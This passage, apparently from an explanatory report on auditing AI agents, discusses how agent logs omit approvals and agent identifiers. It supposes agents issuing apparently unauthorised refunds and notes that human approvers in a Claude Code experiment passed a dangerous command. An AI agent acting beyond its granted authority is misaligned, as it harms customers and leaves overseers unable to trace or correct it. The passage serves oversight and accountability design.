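| The operator withholds facts | Only if an outsider has a copy or a right to one |
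| The finding comes too late | Not unless someone also reviews the log sooner |

Another gap affects software agents, whose logs can record every action but omit who allowed it. In *The Agent Runtime Has to Become Inspectable*, an opinion piece co-credited to a bot, Zinner (2026) imagines an engineer whose dashboards show a successful run when a customer's compliance office asks who approved it. The trace lists every step the agent took, but not the policy it was following or whether it needed a person's permission.

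A study summarised by Le Fil IA examined four widely used agent frameworks, none of which kept approval records or lasting agent identifiers. Suppose an auditor finds 12 apparently unauthorised refunds in a month of traces. Without approval records, the auditor can't tell whether a manager had agreed to them. Without lasting identifiers, the auditor also can't tell whether one agent made all 12, which might call for shutting it down, or 12 agents made one each, which would point to a fault in their shared instructions.

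Zinner proposes that records separate what an agent was authorised to do from what it did, and what it claimed had happened from what someone can confirm. For a refund, the record could include the agent's identifier, the approver's name, the spending limit, the request as the approver saw it and the bank's confirmation. Developers have to build this in beforehand, because an auditor can't reliably recover a permission that nobody recorded.

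An approval record can give a false impression of oversight. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A log would record their approval, but not whether they had read the command.
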